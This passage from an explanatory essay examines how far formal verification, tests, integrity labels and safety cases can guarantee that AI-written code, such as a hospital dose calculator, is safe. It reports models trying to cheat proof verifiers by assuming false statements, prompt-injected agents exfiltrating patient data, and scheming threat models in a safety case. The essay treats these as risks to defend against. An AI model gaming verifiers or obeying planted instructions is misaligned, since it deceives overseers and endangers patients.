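Now suppose that a limit of 20 is right for an adult but that a newborn can safely receive no more than 2. A physician means to order a dose of 1 for a one-kilogram newborn and types 10. With a concentration of 2,000, the program returns 0.3 millilitres per hour instead of 0.03. Both postconditions hold and the proof is valid, but the child gets five times the highest safe dose. The real norepinephrine error in the neonatal unit involved the same two rates.

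The pharmacy could repair this by making the limit depend on the patient:

```dafny
  ensures ok <==> dose <= (if weight < 5.0 then 2.0 else 20.0)
```

But someone has to notice that newborns need a different limit and know what it is. Another patient may need a lower limit for a reason other than weight, such as failing kidneys. A verifier can't reveal these exceptions, because it only compares the program with the numbers in the specification.

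Dafny also ignores the comments at the top that state the units, so the units affect the proof only through the equation. If the agent writes the specification too, and still wrongly believes that doses arrive in milligrams, it will put the factor of 1,000 in both the specification and the code. The proof will then succeed even though every rate is a thousand times too high.

### How often can models write the proofs?

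Language models now do much of the proof search that Necula found so hard. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models a formal specification and asked for a program and a proof that the program meets it, a task they call "vericoding". The tasks were in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs). On most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

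At least one of nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model did considerably worse in each language. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that Lean's figure is low because models have seen Lean used mainly for mathematics. Verus requires proofs about details such as numbers too large for the machine's integers, a problem Dafny avoids because its integers have no size limit.

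Two benchmarks are harder in different ways. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 whole projects in Lean, in which an agent has 90 minutes to write all the code and prove every specification.

| Benchmark | Language | What the model receives | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
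| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny | Specification | 67.5% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Verus | Specification | 30.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Lean | Specification | 17.9% |
| Xie and colleagues | Verus | Specification and correct code | 13.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | Verus | Description in English | 6.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | Lean | Specifications for a whole project | 27 of 43 projects |

The rows aren't comparable, and the last one doesn't mean that Lean has become easier than Dafny. The agents in *Vero* could run Lean and read its feedback throughout, whereas the models in *VeriContest* had a single attempt. When Xie and colleagues let GPT-5.5 repair failed proofs on a subset of 200 problems, its success rate rose from 14.5% after one round to 48.5% after ten. *AxDafny* (2026) also reports that continued attempts help most when a model has to write the whole program. None of these results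 include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so current rates may be higher.

Writing proofs is still much harder for models than writing programs. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems in *VeriContest* when it didn't have to prove anything. In *Vero*, it proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 projects, because the remaining ones tended to depend on the same missing steps. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight projects.

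Even a low success rate can be useful when a proof is required, because a failed attempt leads to a rejection rather than a faulty program. The hospital would then have to wait or ask a person to finish the proof. `dose.py` is also far simpler than most of these tasks. But it calculates with floating-point numbers, which computers round, so the exact equation in the pump specification would need a small tolerance. Verus also doesn't support floating-point numbers, so Xie and colleagues had to exclude problems that need them.

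### What a "verified" label can leave out

A verifier accepts a program if it meets its specification, however little the specification requires. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method that generates Python code by way of Dafny. On HumanEval, a set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had established little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

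That last figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, since a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition. The method's example prompt also contained no postconditions, and the model largely copied the prompt's form. Still, the statement that 99.1% of the programs were "verified" is misleading on its own.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested a system of their own that requires each component to have at least one postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Of its fully verified Rust programs, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, with a specification that only requires the answer to be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. (A few of the failures may have come from translation or from the tests.)

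Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions from the vericoding benchmark by hand and judged that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak.

Better specifications would help a great deal if people could get them. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and tested Claude Opus 4.8 with and without them. The model resolved 85.0% of the issues without a specification and 95.1% on average with a correct one. When it had to write its own, the rate stayed at about 85%.

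A panel of model auditors passed only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote for itself. Most often, a specification failed because it described some functions correctly but left out others that the issue also concerned. For the pump, that would be like proving the rate formula but leaving out the check on the maximum.

The gain to 95.1% is probably more than a team could expect in ordinary work, because Ma and colleagues' system had the official fix and the hidden tests when it wrote the correct specifications. It also checked whether a program could satisfy each specification and still fail those tests. An engineer who asks an agent for a repair has neither the fix nor the tests. But the pharmacist knows the unit and the maximum dose, so a person could write the few lines of specification that matter for a program like `dose.py`.

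### Tests and static analysis before merging

Most software teams use gates instead of proofs. A gate is an automatic check that a change must pass before anyone can merge it. The usual gates are tests, which run the program on chosen inputs, and static analysis, which inspects the code without running it.

Ma and colleagues measured how much a test gate misses. Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed all the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. For each patch, a model then tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the official fix would pass. Only 58.2% of the issues had a patch that also passed this check. The difference is 26.8% of the issues, or almost a third of the patches that had passed the hidden tests. Some of those patches may be acceptable, because a patch can differ from the official fix on an input that the issue doesn't mention. But even if half of them were harmless,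 the hidden tests would have let through a faulty patch for about one issue in eight.

Who supplies the expected answers matters more than how many tests there are. A single test with a 70-kilogram patient would catch the error in run B, provided that the pharmacist, not the agent, worked out the expected rate.

A proof is better at catching errors that affect only some inputs. Suppose an agent fixes the crash on "70.5" by dropping everything after the decimal point. The test at 70 kilograms passes, and an adult of 70.5 kilograms gets nearly the right rate. But a newborn of 1.9 kilograms is treated as weighing 1 kilogram and gets little more than half the intended dose. The equation in the specification has to hold for every weight, so the verifier would reject this program.

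Static analysis works well for faults with a recognisable form. An analyser could warn that `dose.py` divides by a concentration that might be zero, but it has no general basis for flagging a multiplication by 1,000. If programmers attach a unit to each quantity, some tools can check that the units agree. Such a tool would catch run B's conversion, provided someone who has seen the order form labels the dose with its unit.

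Static checks can also inspect a specification. Vempaty and colleagues wrote a check that rejects a component unless at least one of its postconditions refers to the separate specification. It takes less than a hundredth of a second per component. They estimate that it rejected about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted in an early version of their system. However, it accepts any postcondition that refers to the specification, even if the definition it refers to is always true.

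Since the gates miss different faults, it makes sense to combine them. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes four layers of checks for security software that agents write in the language Ada. A prover rules out whole classes of fault for all inputs. Tests against established programs such as OpenSSH check that the new software can communicate with them, which the proofs don't cover. Further tests check that a program's running time doesn't reveal secrets.

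The gates also have to work when the agent tries to cheat. Models in the vericoding experiments sometimes tried to bypass the verifier. One known trick is a command that makes the verifier assume a false statement, from which anything can be proved. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unfinished in *Vero*, the grader rejected 14% because it classed the attempted proofs as cheating. The grader copies only the agent's permitted changes into a clean version of the project, so edits to the specifications have no effect.

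The sandbox can prevent the agent from changing the pharmacist's specification and tests, which someone else will use to judge `dose.py`. If those files are in `/work/pump`, the engineer can make them read-only, as Codex does with its own settings. A file rule can't be used to determine whether `dose.py` is correct.

### Marking output as untrusted

A gate works only on code that passes through it, and people can bypass it. Another approach is to attach an integrity label to the output, marking it as untrusted until a named check endorses it. Tether's labels, by contrast, record which files hold secrets.

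So far, researchers have mainly used integrity labels to protect agents from hidden instructions. CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts values from untrusted material, such as emails, but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks those records against a policy.

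Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can change the address, but can't add a second email to the program, because the first model wrote the program without access to the notes. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so the policy can require the user to confirm it.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, applies labels to the separate fields of a tool call. Let W be text that an attacker could have written and X a field that determines what the call does, such as the choice of tool, the file path or the approval status. The rule is

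W ↛ X unless W → D → X

where D is a "typed release", a value that trusted code has checked for one particular field. For example, an error log may supply the path of the file that failed. Trusted code confirms that the path lies inside the project, and the agent can then use it as the file to open. The same log can't choose the tool or mark a change as approved, even if it contains the word "approved".

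Code gets stricter treatment because it can run wherever it ends up. Before the agent can apply a patch, a validator has to authorise the exact change it will make. In 400 test jobs on software projects, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action. The agents completed 231 of the jobs safely but left many unfinished.

An authorised patch can still be wrong, and Santos-Grueiro says his system does not assess the quality of the work. Its labels establish who had the authority to make a change. In run B, the engineer asked for a new `dose.py`, the agent wrote one in the right place, and no attacker was involved.

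A hospital could use labels for correctness if each endorsement named a suitable check. The build server might treat every file from an agent as untrusted and refuse to package it until the record shows, say, "proved against the pharmacy's specification, version 3". This would tell the person who installs the program more than a colleague's approval would, and it would make it obvious when a file is marked "verified" without naming a check. But the label can't be more reliable than the check. If version 3 has the wrong limit for newborns, a program proved against it would be endorsed and still be dangerous.

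Copying by hand removes the label altogether. In Santos-Grueiro's design, untrusted text that the agent quotes in a comment stays labeled as untrusted, and any protected system that reads it later must treat it that way. But the design doesn't track text that a person copies. When the engineer copies the `chmod` command from the chat into her terminal, the terminal receives it as keystrokes from an administrator, a source it is supposed to trust. Similarly, when the nurse types 150 into the pump, the pump records it as a nurse's order.

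The build server can partly remedy this for files by keeping a list of fingerprints, short codes calculated from the contents of each endorsed file, and rejecting any file whose fingerprint isn't listed. A file that someone brought over on a memory stick would then be untrusted by default, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of basing access on permission. This works because the hospital controls what the build server accepts, but the hospital can't attach a fingerprint to a number that a nurse reads and types.

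### Permissions that travel with the program

After delivery, the hospital could also run `dose.py` in a sandbox instead of giving it the full rights of whoever starts it. The sandbox would have its own permission policy, which would block network connections and writes and allow reads only from the program's own folder and Python's libraries.

A policy like this is easier to write for `dose.py` than for the agent, because the finished program has one fixed job and needs almost no access, while nobody could predict what the agent would need. The agent could even draft the policy, since it can list the files the program opens. However, the hospital should treat the draft as a request and decide for itself what to grant, just as the receiver sets the policy in Necula's scheme.

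This policy protects well against data theft. Suppose hidden instructions led the agent to add a line of code, or a library, that sends each patient's weight and dose to an outside server. The addition might get through review, and tests of the calculated rates would pass because it doesn't change them. But the policy would block the connection every time. It also prevents the program from altering other files on the hospital's computers, whether maliciously or by mistake. And it limits the damage from an undiscovered fault, because an attacker who takes control of the program gets only its few permissions.

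A wrong dose is different, because `dose.py` is supposed to return a rate. The programs from runs A and B both read three numbers and return one, so the policy must allow both or block both in the hospital, as it did in the sandbox.

The hospital could add a rule about the number itself. A small wrapper, written by someone other than the agent, would run the program and check the answer before the screen displays it. For a formula this short, the wrapper can test the whole equation:

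rate × conc = dose × weight × 60 (allowing for rounding)

Checking each result at run time would catch run B's error on the first use, without any proof. But the nurse at the bedside would then get no answer, whereas a check before merging would have found the fault while the engineer still had time to fix it. Many programs also produce results that are hard to check as they are produced, such as a prediction or a long schedule.

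The wrapper can also enforce the maximum dose, but it needs a source for that figure. If it uses the 20 in the pharmacy's original specification, it will display the rate for the newborn whose physician typed 10.

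## Can a safety guarantee take in what people do with the output?

A wrapper can correctly enforce a limit meant for adults and still display a rate that is dangerous for a newborn. A guarantee would have to cover the patient as well as the program to rule out that outcome in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows such a guarantee, because its world model can describe anything an AI system affects.

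The definition's coverage requirement is that the world model must include every future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also over-approximate these effects, which means allowing for more behaviour than will really occur. If real events stay within what the model allows, a proof that covers everything the model allows also covers them.

### What counts as relevant

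Under the coverage requirement, the engineer can choose to keep a specification that mentions only files, hosts and privileges, for which a model of the operating system is enough. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) recommends symbolic rules of this kind for agents in specialised commercial settings. It argues that they prevent a large class of violations without making agents less useful, but concedes that some requirements still depend on an AI model's judgement.

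She can instead write the rule the hospital cares about, such as "no patient receives an unsafe dose because of a program the agent wrote". The world model must then include the order form, the patient, the bag, the pump and everyone who handles the program before it reaches the ward.

A safety guarantee can easily leave out the people who use an agent's output. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch an agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment. Its world model covers the human body and environmental factors, but they don't mention the doctor who reads the recommendation or the patient who may not follow it. Elsewhere, though, they expect that many world models will have to include human behaviour.

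They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, so they suggest a nondeterministic model, which lists things each person might do without predicting which one will happen. The verifier has to check them all. Their formal definition also allows probabilities.

For the pump, let o be the agent's output and u a way of using it, including the patient and the equipment. Let harm(o, u) be true if that use hurts someone. There are then three ways to model people, and each requires something different of the output:

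- **People may do anything:** harm(o, u) is false for every possible u.
- **People follow a procedure:** harm(o, u) is false for every u that the procedure permits.
- **People's behaviour has probabilities:** the total probability of every u for which harm(o, u) is true is below an agreed limit.

### If people may do anything

Moon and Varshney's theorem holds for any model because it assumes the model could take any action. A guarantee that made the same assumption about people would hold no matter what a nurse or engineer did with the output.

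However, even the correct `dose.py` from run A fails this test, because a nurse can enter the wrong concentration for the bag. Any dose calculator can be used in a way that causes harm, and so can most other useful code. A file-copying tool, for example, can overwrite the only copy of a patient's record.

*AI Harness* (2026) describes the difficulty in terms of a control that acts before an adverse event. If the control can't predict the event, it can't adapt its action, so the action has to be safe against every disturbance the designers assume is possible. A gate that releases `dose.py` is in this position because it acts weeks before a nurse enters any figures.

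*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) finds a related conflict in formal models of an AI that can help a defender or an attacker. An AI without situational awareness can't be maximally helpful to the defender unless it is also maximally harmful. But in some cases, an AI that chooses which information to reveal can be maximally helpful to the defender and no help to the attacker. The conflict therefore depends partly on what the AI knows about the situation, and a file in `/work/pump` can't supply that information about the ward.

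Equipment can make the assumption more useful. If a pump physically can't exceed 1,000 millilitres per hour, the engineer can guarantee that no patient gets more than that, whatever people do. But limiting the rate doesn't rule out harm, since run B's overdose for the newborn is well below that ceiling. A ceiling low enough for newborns would make the pump useless for some adults. The hospital could buy separate pumps for newborns, but it would then depend on staff to pick the right one.

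### If people follow a procedure

Suppose the hospital requires a pharmacist to compare the program's rates with hand-calculated ones before anyone installs it, and a second nurse to check each entry against the bag and the order. The engineer might then be able to prove that no patient gets an unsafe dose if everyone follows the procedure and each check works as intended.

That is a useful result, because it tells the hospital which steps it can't skip. But the guarantee no longer holds whatever people do. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

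(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each infusion counts as a step, and the chance that somebody departs from the procedure is at most 1 in 1,000 per step, then over 1,000 infusions the proof guarantees only a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, probability that nobody is harmed. The real probability is probably much higher, since most departures harm nobody.

The hospital can make the assumption more likely to hold by automating some of the steps. For example, a scanner could read the concentration from the bag's label and send it to the pump, so nobody has to type it. The build server could block packaging of the program until the pharmacist has recorded the comparison. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring a system for signs that its world model is inaccurate and disabling it if they appear. Some systems need a trustworthy backup for this, because stopping suddenly is itself dangerous. Their example is a self-driving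 car in use, and a pump halfway through an infusion has the same problem.

Installing the software also doesn't put a procedure in place. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use) for its AI models that rested partly on the premise that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that DeepMind had provided no formal threat modelling, case studies or empirical evidence for this premise.

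Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a customer who acquires the model from Google doesn't acquire Google's oversight, even if that oversight is excellent. Similarly, another hospital that copies `dose.py` gets the program and perhaps its proof, but not the pharmacist.

### If people's behaviour has probabilities

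The engineer could instead estimate how often people fail. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes in a year, 2% of them contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch 70% of those faults. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The expected number that reach use is

1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.70) = 6

With this risk estimate, the hospital can compare the risk with a limit and work out whether better review would be worth the cost. The estimate doesn't identify the six faulty changes, and the number of patients harmed depends on what each fault does.

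But reviewers catch some kinds of fault more often than others. Suppose they catch 90% of obvious faults, such as a program that crashes, and 10% of plausible ones, such as run B's conversion from milligrams. If the 70% was measured on a test set in which three quarters of the faults were obvious, it may be far too high for the agent's work, because an agent that runs its own tests will remove many obvious faults before a reviewer sees the change.

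| | Test set | Agent's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults (90% caught) | 15 | 5 |
| Plausible faults (10% caught) | 5 | 15 |
| Total caught | 14 | 6 |
| Total missed | 6 | 14 |

Both columns have 20 faults and equally good reviewers, but more than twice as many faults get through in the second.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. If each reviewer misses 30% of faults and their mistakes are independent, both miss 9%, which leaves about 2 of the 20 faults. But plausible faults tend to fool both reviewers. With the agent's mix of faults, about 12 would get past two reviewers, even if their mistakes were independent within each type of fault. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication for redundant components and state that the failures must be independent.

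The system itself can also change the probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them, so that an earlier safety test no longer applies. Similarly, the 70% would no longer hold if reviewers paid less attention after a series of good changes. A hospital would also struggle to find a realistic starting figure, because studies have measured approvals during a run better than they have measured the share of serious faults that professionals catch in an agent's finished changes.

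### The dispute over proofs about the world

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so strong guarantees won't extend to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They didn't prove that the rover would land safely, which also depended on the hardware and on conditions on Mars. Human bodies and minds are even harder to model, and a perfect model would still need accurate data about the starting conditions.

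Defenders reply that engineers can design software, machines and social arrangements to be verifiable instead of verifying the world as it is, and that an untrusted AI can supply a proof with each design it proposes. For physical systems, defenders expect to build on existing formal models from physics and engineering. This reply is sound for `dose.py`, and the bag scanner shows that it can also apply to parts of a hospital. But engineers can't design the newborn to be verifiable, and staff on a busy ward may find a procedure hard to follow even if it is easy to verify.

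Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They note that even a perfect model of physical dynamics couldn't show on its own whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They argue that a world model should represent its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is only as strong as the model is reliable. They also recommend conservative specifications, which are sufficient for safety but may reject some safe behaviour.

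A conservative approach works well when it's clear whether a higher or lower value is safer. If the hospital isn't sure of a baby's weight, it can calculate the maximum dose from the lowest plausible weight. But for many drugs, too small a dose is also dangerous. If the hospital doesn't know whether the form uses milligrams or micrograms, there may be no rate that is safe in both cases.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That is a reasonable reply for deliberate schemes, but it doesn't help much here. Run B's error required no plan, and the agent made it because its model of the hospital was wrong.

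Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing library, objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He still considers formal verification an important part of a wider set of methods.

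For the sandbox rules, moving the problem into the world model is worthwhile because engineers built the operating system, can test it thoroughly and can reuse the model for every agent. A model of one hospital would be harder to build and less reliable. The engineer, a pharmacist and a nurse might find the unit error, the newborn limit and the wrong bag more quickly by meeting than by building such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues' best response is that any approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. But once the pharmacist has listed the assumptions, formalising them helps only if someone can calculate with them. That is possible for the relation between concentration and rate, but probably not for whether a tired nurse will question a number.

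Hatfield-Dodds also warns that a system that only gives advice can easily become an agent. Someone only has to ask it for the best action in a form that a machine can execute, then write a trivial loop that executes each answer. This could defeat a guarantee that relies on people following a procedure. If a hospital proves its system safe on the assumption that a nurse reads every rate, and later connects the program directly to the pump, the proof no longer applies.

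### Is every specification of harm incomplete?

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that no specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as "harm" can be complete. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly proves that, under certain conditions, a safe objective must encode an impractically large amount of information about what people value.

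The pharmacy's single dose limit was incomplete in this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that incompleteness alone doesn't make a specification unsafe, because the effect of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. A specification for `dose.py` can safely omit almost everything people care about, since the program only returns a number, but it can't safely omit newborns.

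The theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, so you can't infer anything about one outcome's value from knowing that another is good. Dosing is more regular, so a short equation covers every weight and concentration. The exceptions for particular patients are closer to this assumption, because someone has to learn many of them separately.

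A formal definition of harm still requires predicting what people would do. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a causal definition, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. For run B, the default could be the ordinary result of correct treatment. But to decide whether delivering the file caused harm, the model has to predict what the staff would have done without it. If they would have calculated the rate correctly by hand, the file caused harm. If they would have made the same mistake, it may not have. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that covering such effects in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

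Young proposes safety bounds that physical mechanisms enforce regardless of what the software does. A pump's maximum rate could be such a bound. It holds even if `dose.py` is wrong and every reviewer missed the error. But someone still has to choose the maximum, and that choice depends on the same incomplete knowledge of patients.

### Attempts to model more of the world

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) addresses the case where nobody knows which world model is correct. It considers many theories of how the world behaves and seeks a conservative bound on the probability of harm under the true one. It needs only a yes-or-no definition of harm. For the pump, one theory might be that the order form uses micrograms and another that it uses milligrams. Until the evidence settles which is right, a cautious system would refuse to release a program that is dangerous under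 either.

This would have stopped run B if the system had considered both units. But the method assumes that the true theory is among those the system considers, so it wouldn't help a system that had never considered a different unit.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys work on learned models that predict the consequences of actions and concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish their safety. A model of a hospital could be right about 99.9% of infusions and still be wrong about the few given to newborns. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and says they "remain challenging to construct".

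The most prominent public effort is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. Its focus has since shifted towards computer systems themselves. In an interview, ARIA (2025) explains that the programme cancelled the selection process for its second technical area and widened the first. The first area had focused on assurance for software that controls physical systems, and it now covers mathematical assurance more broadly, including software and hardware verification.

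ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that would let fleets of agents produce formally verified work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the programme will demonstrate the toolkit's value in cybersecurity. It attributes the change in focus to rapid progress in AI, not to the impossibility of modelling the wider world. The revised thesis still names energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as applications. But its clearest commitments now concern software and hardware, for which a specification can be complete without describing the place where the output is used, such as a hospital ward.

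Dalrymple, now a technical adviser to the programme, also sounds less confident about the timing. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports his view that, given the economic pressure, the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems probably won't arrive in time. He recommends controlling and mitigating the downsides as the next best option.

### A safety case for a coding agent

A safety case can combine different kinds of evidence, such as a proof about a sandbox, a test of a physical limit and an estimate of how many faults reviewers miss. Barrett and colleagues drafted a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people and whose developers want to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

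Their target is a probability below 1 in 10,000 that three months of using the agent will cause unacceptable harm. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million over the lifetime of the products. Half of this allowance is for human malice, with a quarter each (1 in 40,000) for honest mistakes and for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues its own goal.

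The part of the draft on scheming separates harm through product code from harm the agent does directly to the company's systems. Permissions matter mostly for direct harm. For product code, the draft relies mainly on code oversight and on physical limits that the agent's code can't override. It also argues that the model lacks the ability to scheme, but Barrett and colleagues expect to remove that argument.

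Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent writes a dangerous change during the three months, and a 1% chance that the robot's physical limits fail to contain it. If code oversight misses such a change with probability m, the risk is

0.10 × 0.01 × m

To keep this below 1 in 40,000, m has to be below 2.5%. Oversight that misses 30%, like the reviewers in the earlier estimate, would give a risk of 3 in 10,000, twelve times the limit. (These inputs are invented, and Barrett and colleagues don't derive their targets.)

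The multiplication also requires the safeguards to fail independently. Barrett and colleagues similarly require that no two parts of code oversight share a way of failing, and they list this as a high-severity open problem. To keep reviewers independent, they propose having two people review each safety-relevant change, without seeing the agent's explanation on the first reading. They would also plant faults and count how many the controls catch.

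Most of this evidence is still "to be gathered". Barrett and colleagues found that they couldn't justify deployment as first planned, so they asked instead whether RobotCorp should fund more work on the controls. One open problem they record is that long-term use of the agent may change employees' behavior in unforeseeable ways. They don't think more evidence or better arguments can solve this problem.

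For the hospital, a case of this kind would need a different emphasis. Run B is an honest mistake, and the draft leaves mistakes to a separate safety case, although its physical limits are meant to contain them too. The draft also doesn't include a proved permission boundary. A hospital could add one, but the risks of direct harm and harm through product code add up:

P(harm) ≤ P(direct harm) + P(harm through product code)

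Even if a perfect proof reduced the first term to zero, the second would stay the same. For `dose.py`, the second term would still depend on the pharmacist's specification, the reviewers, the pump and the nurse.
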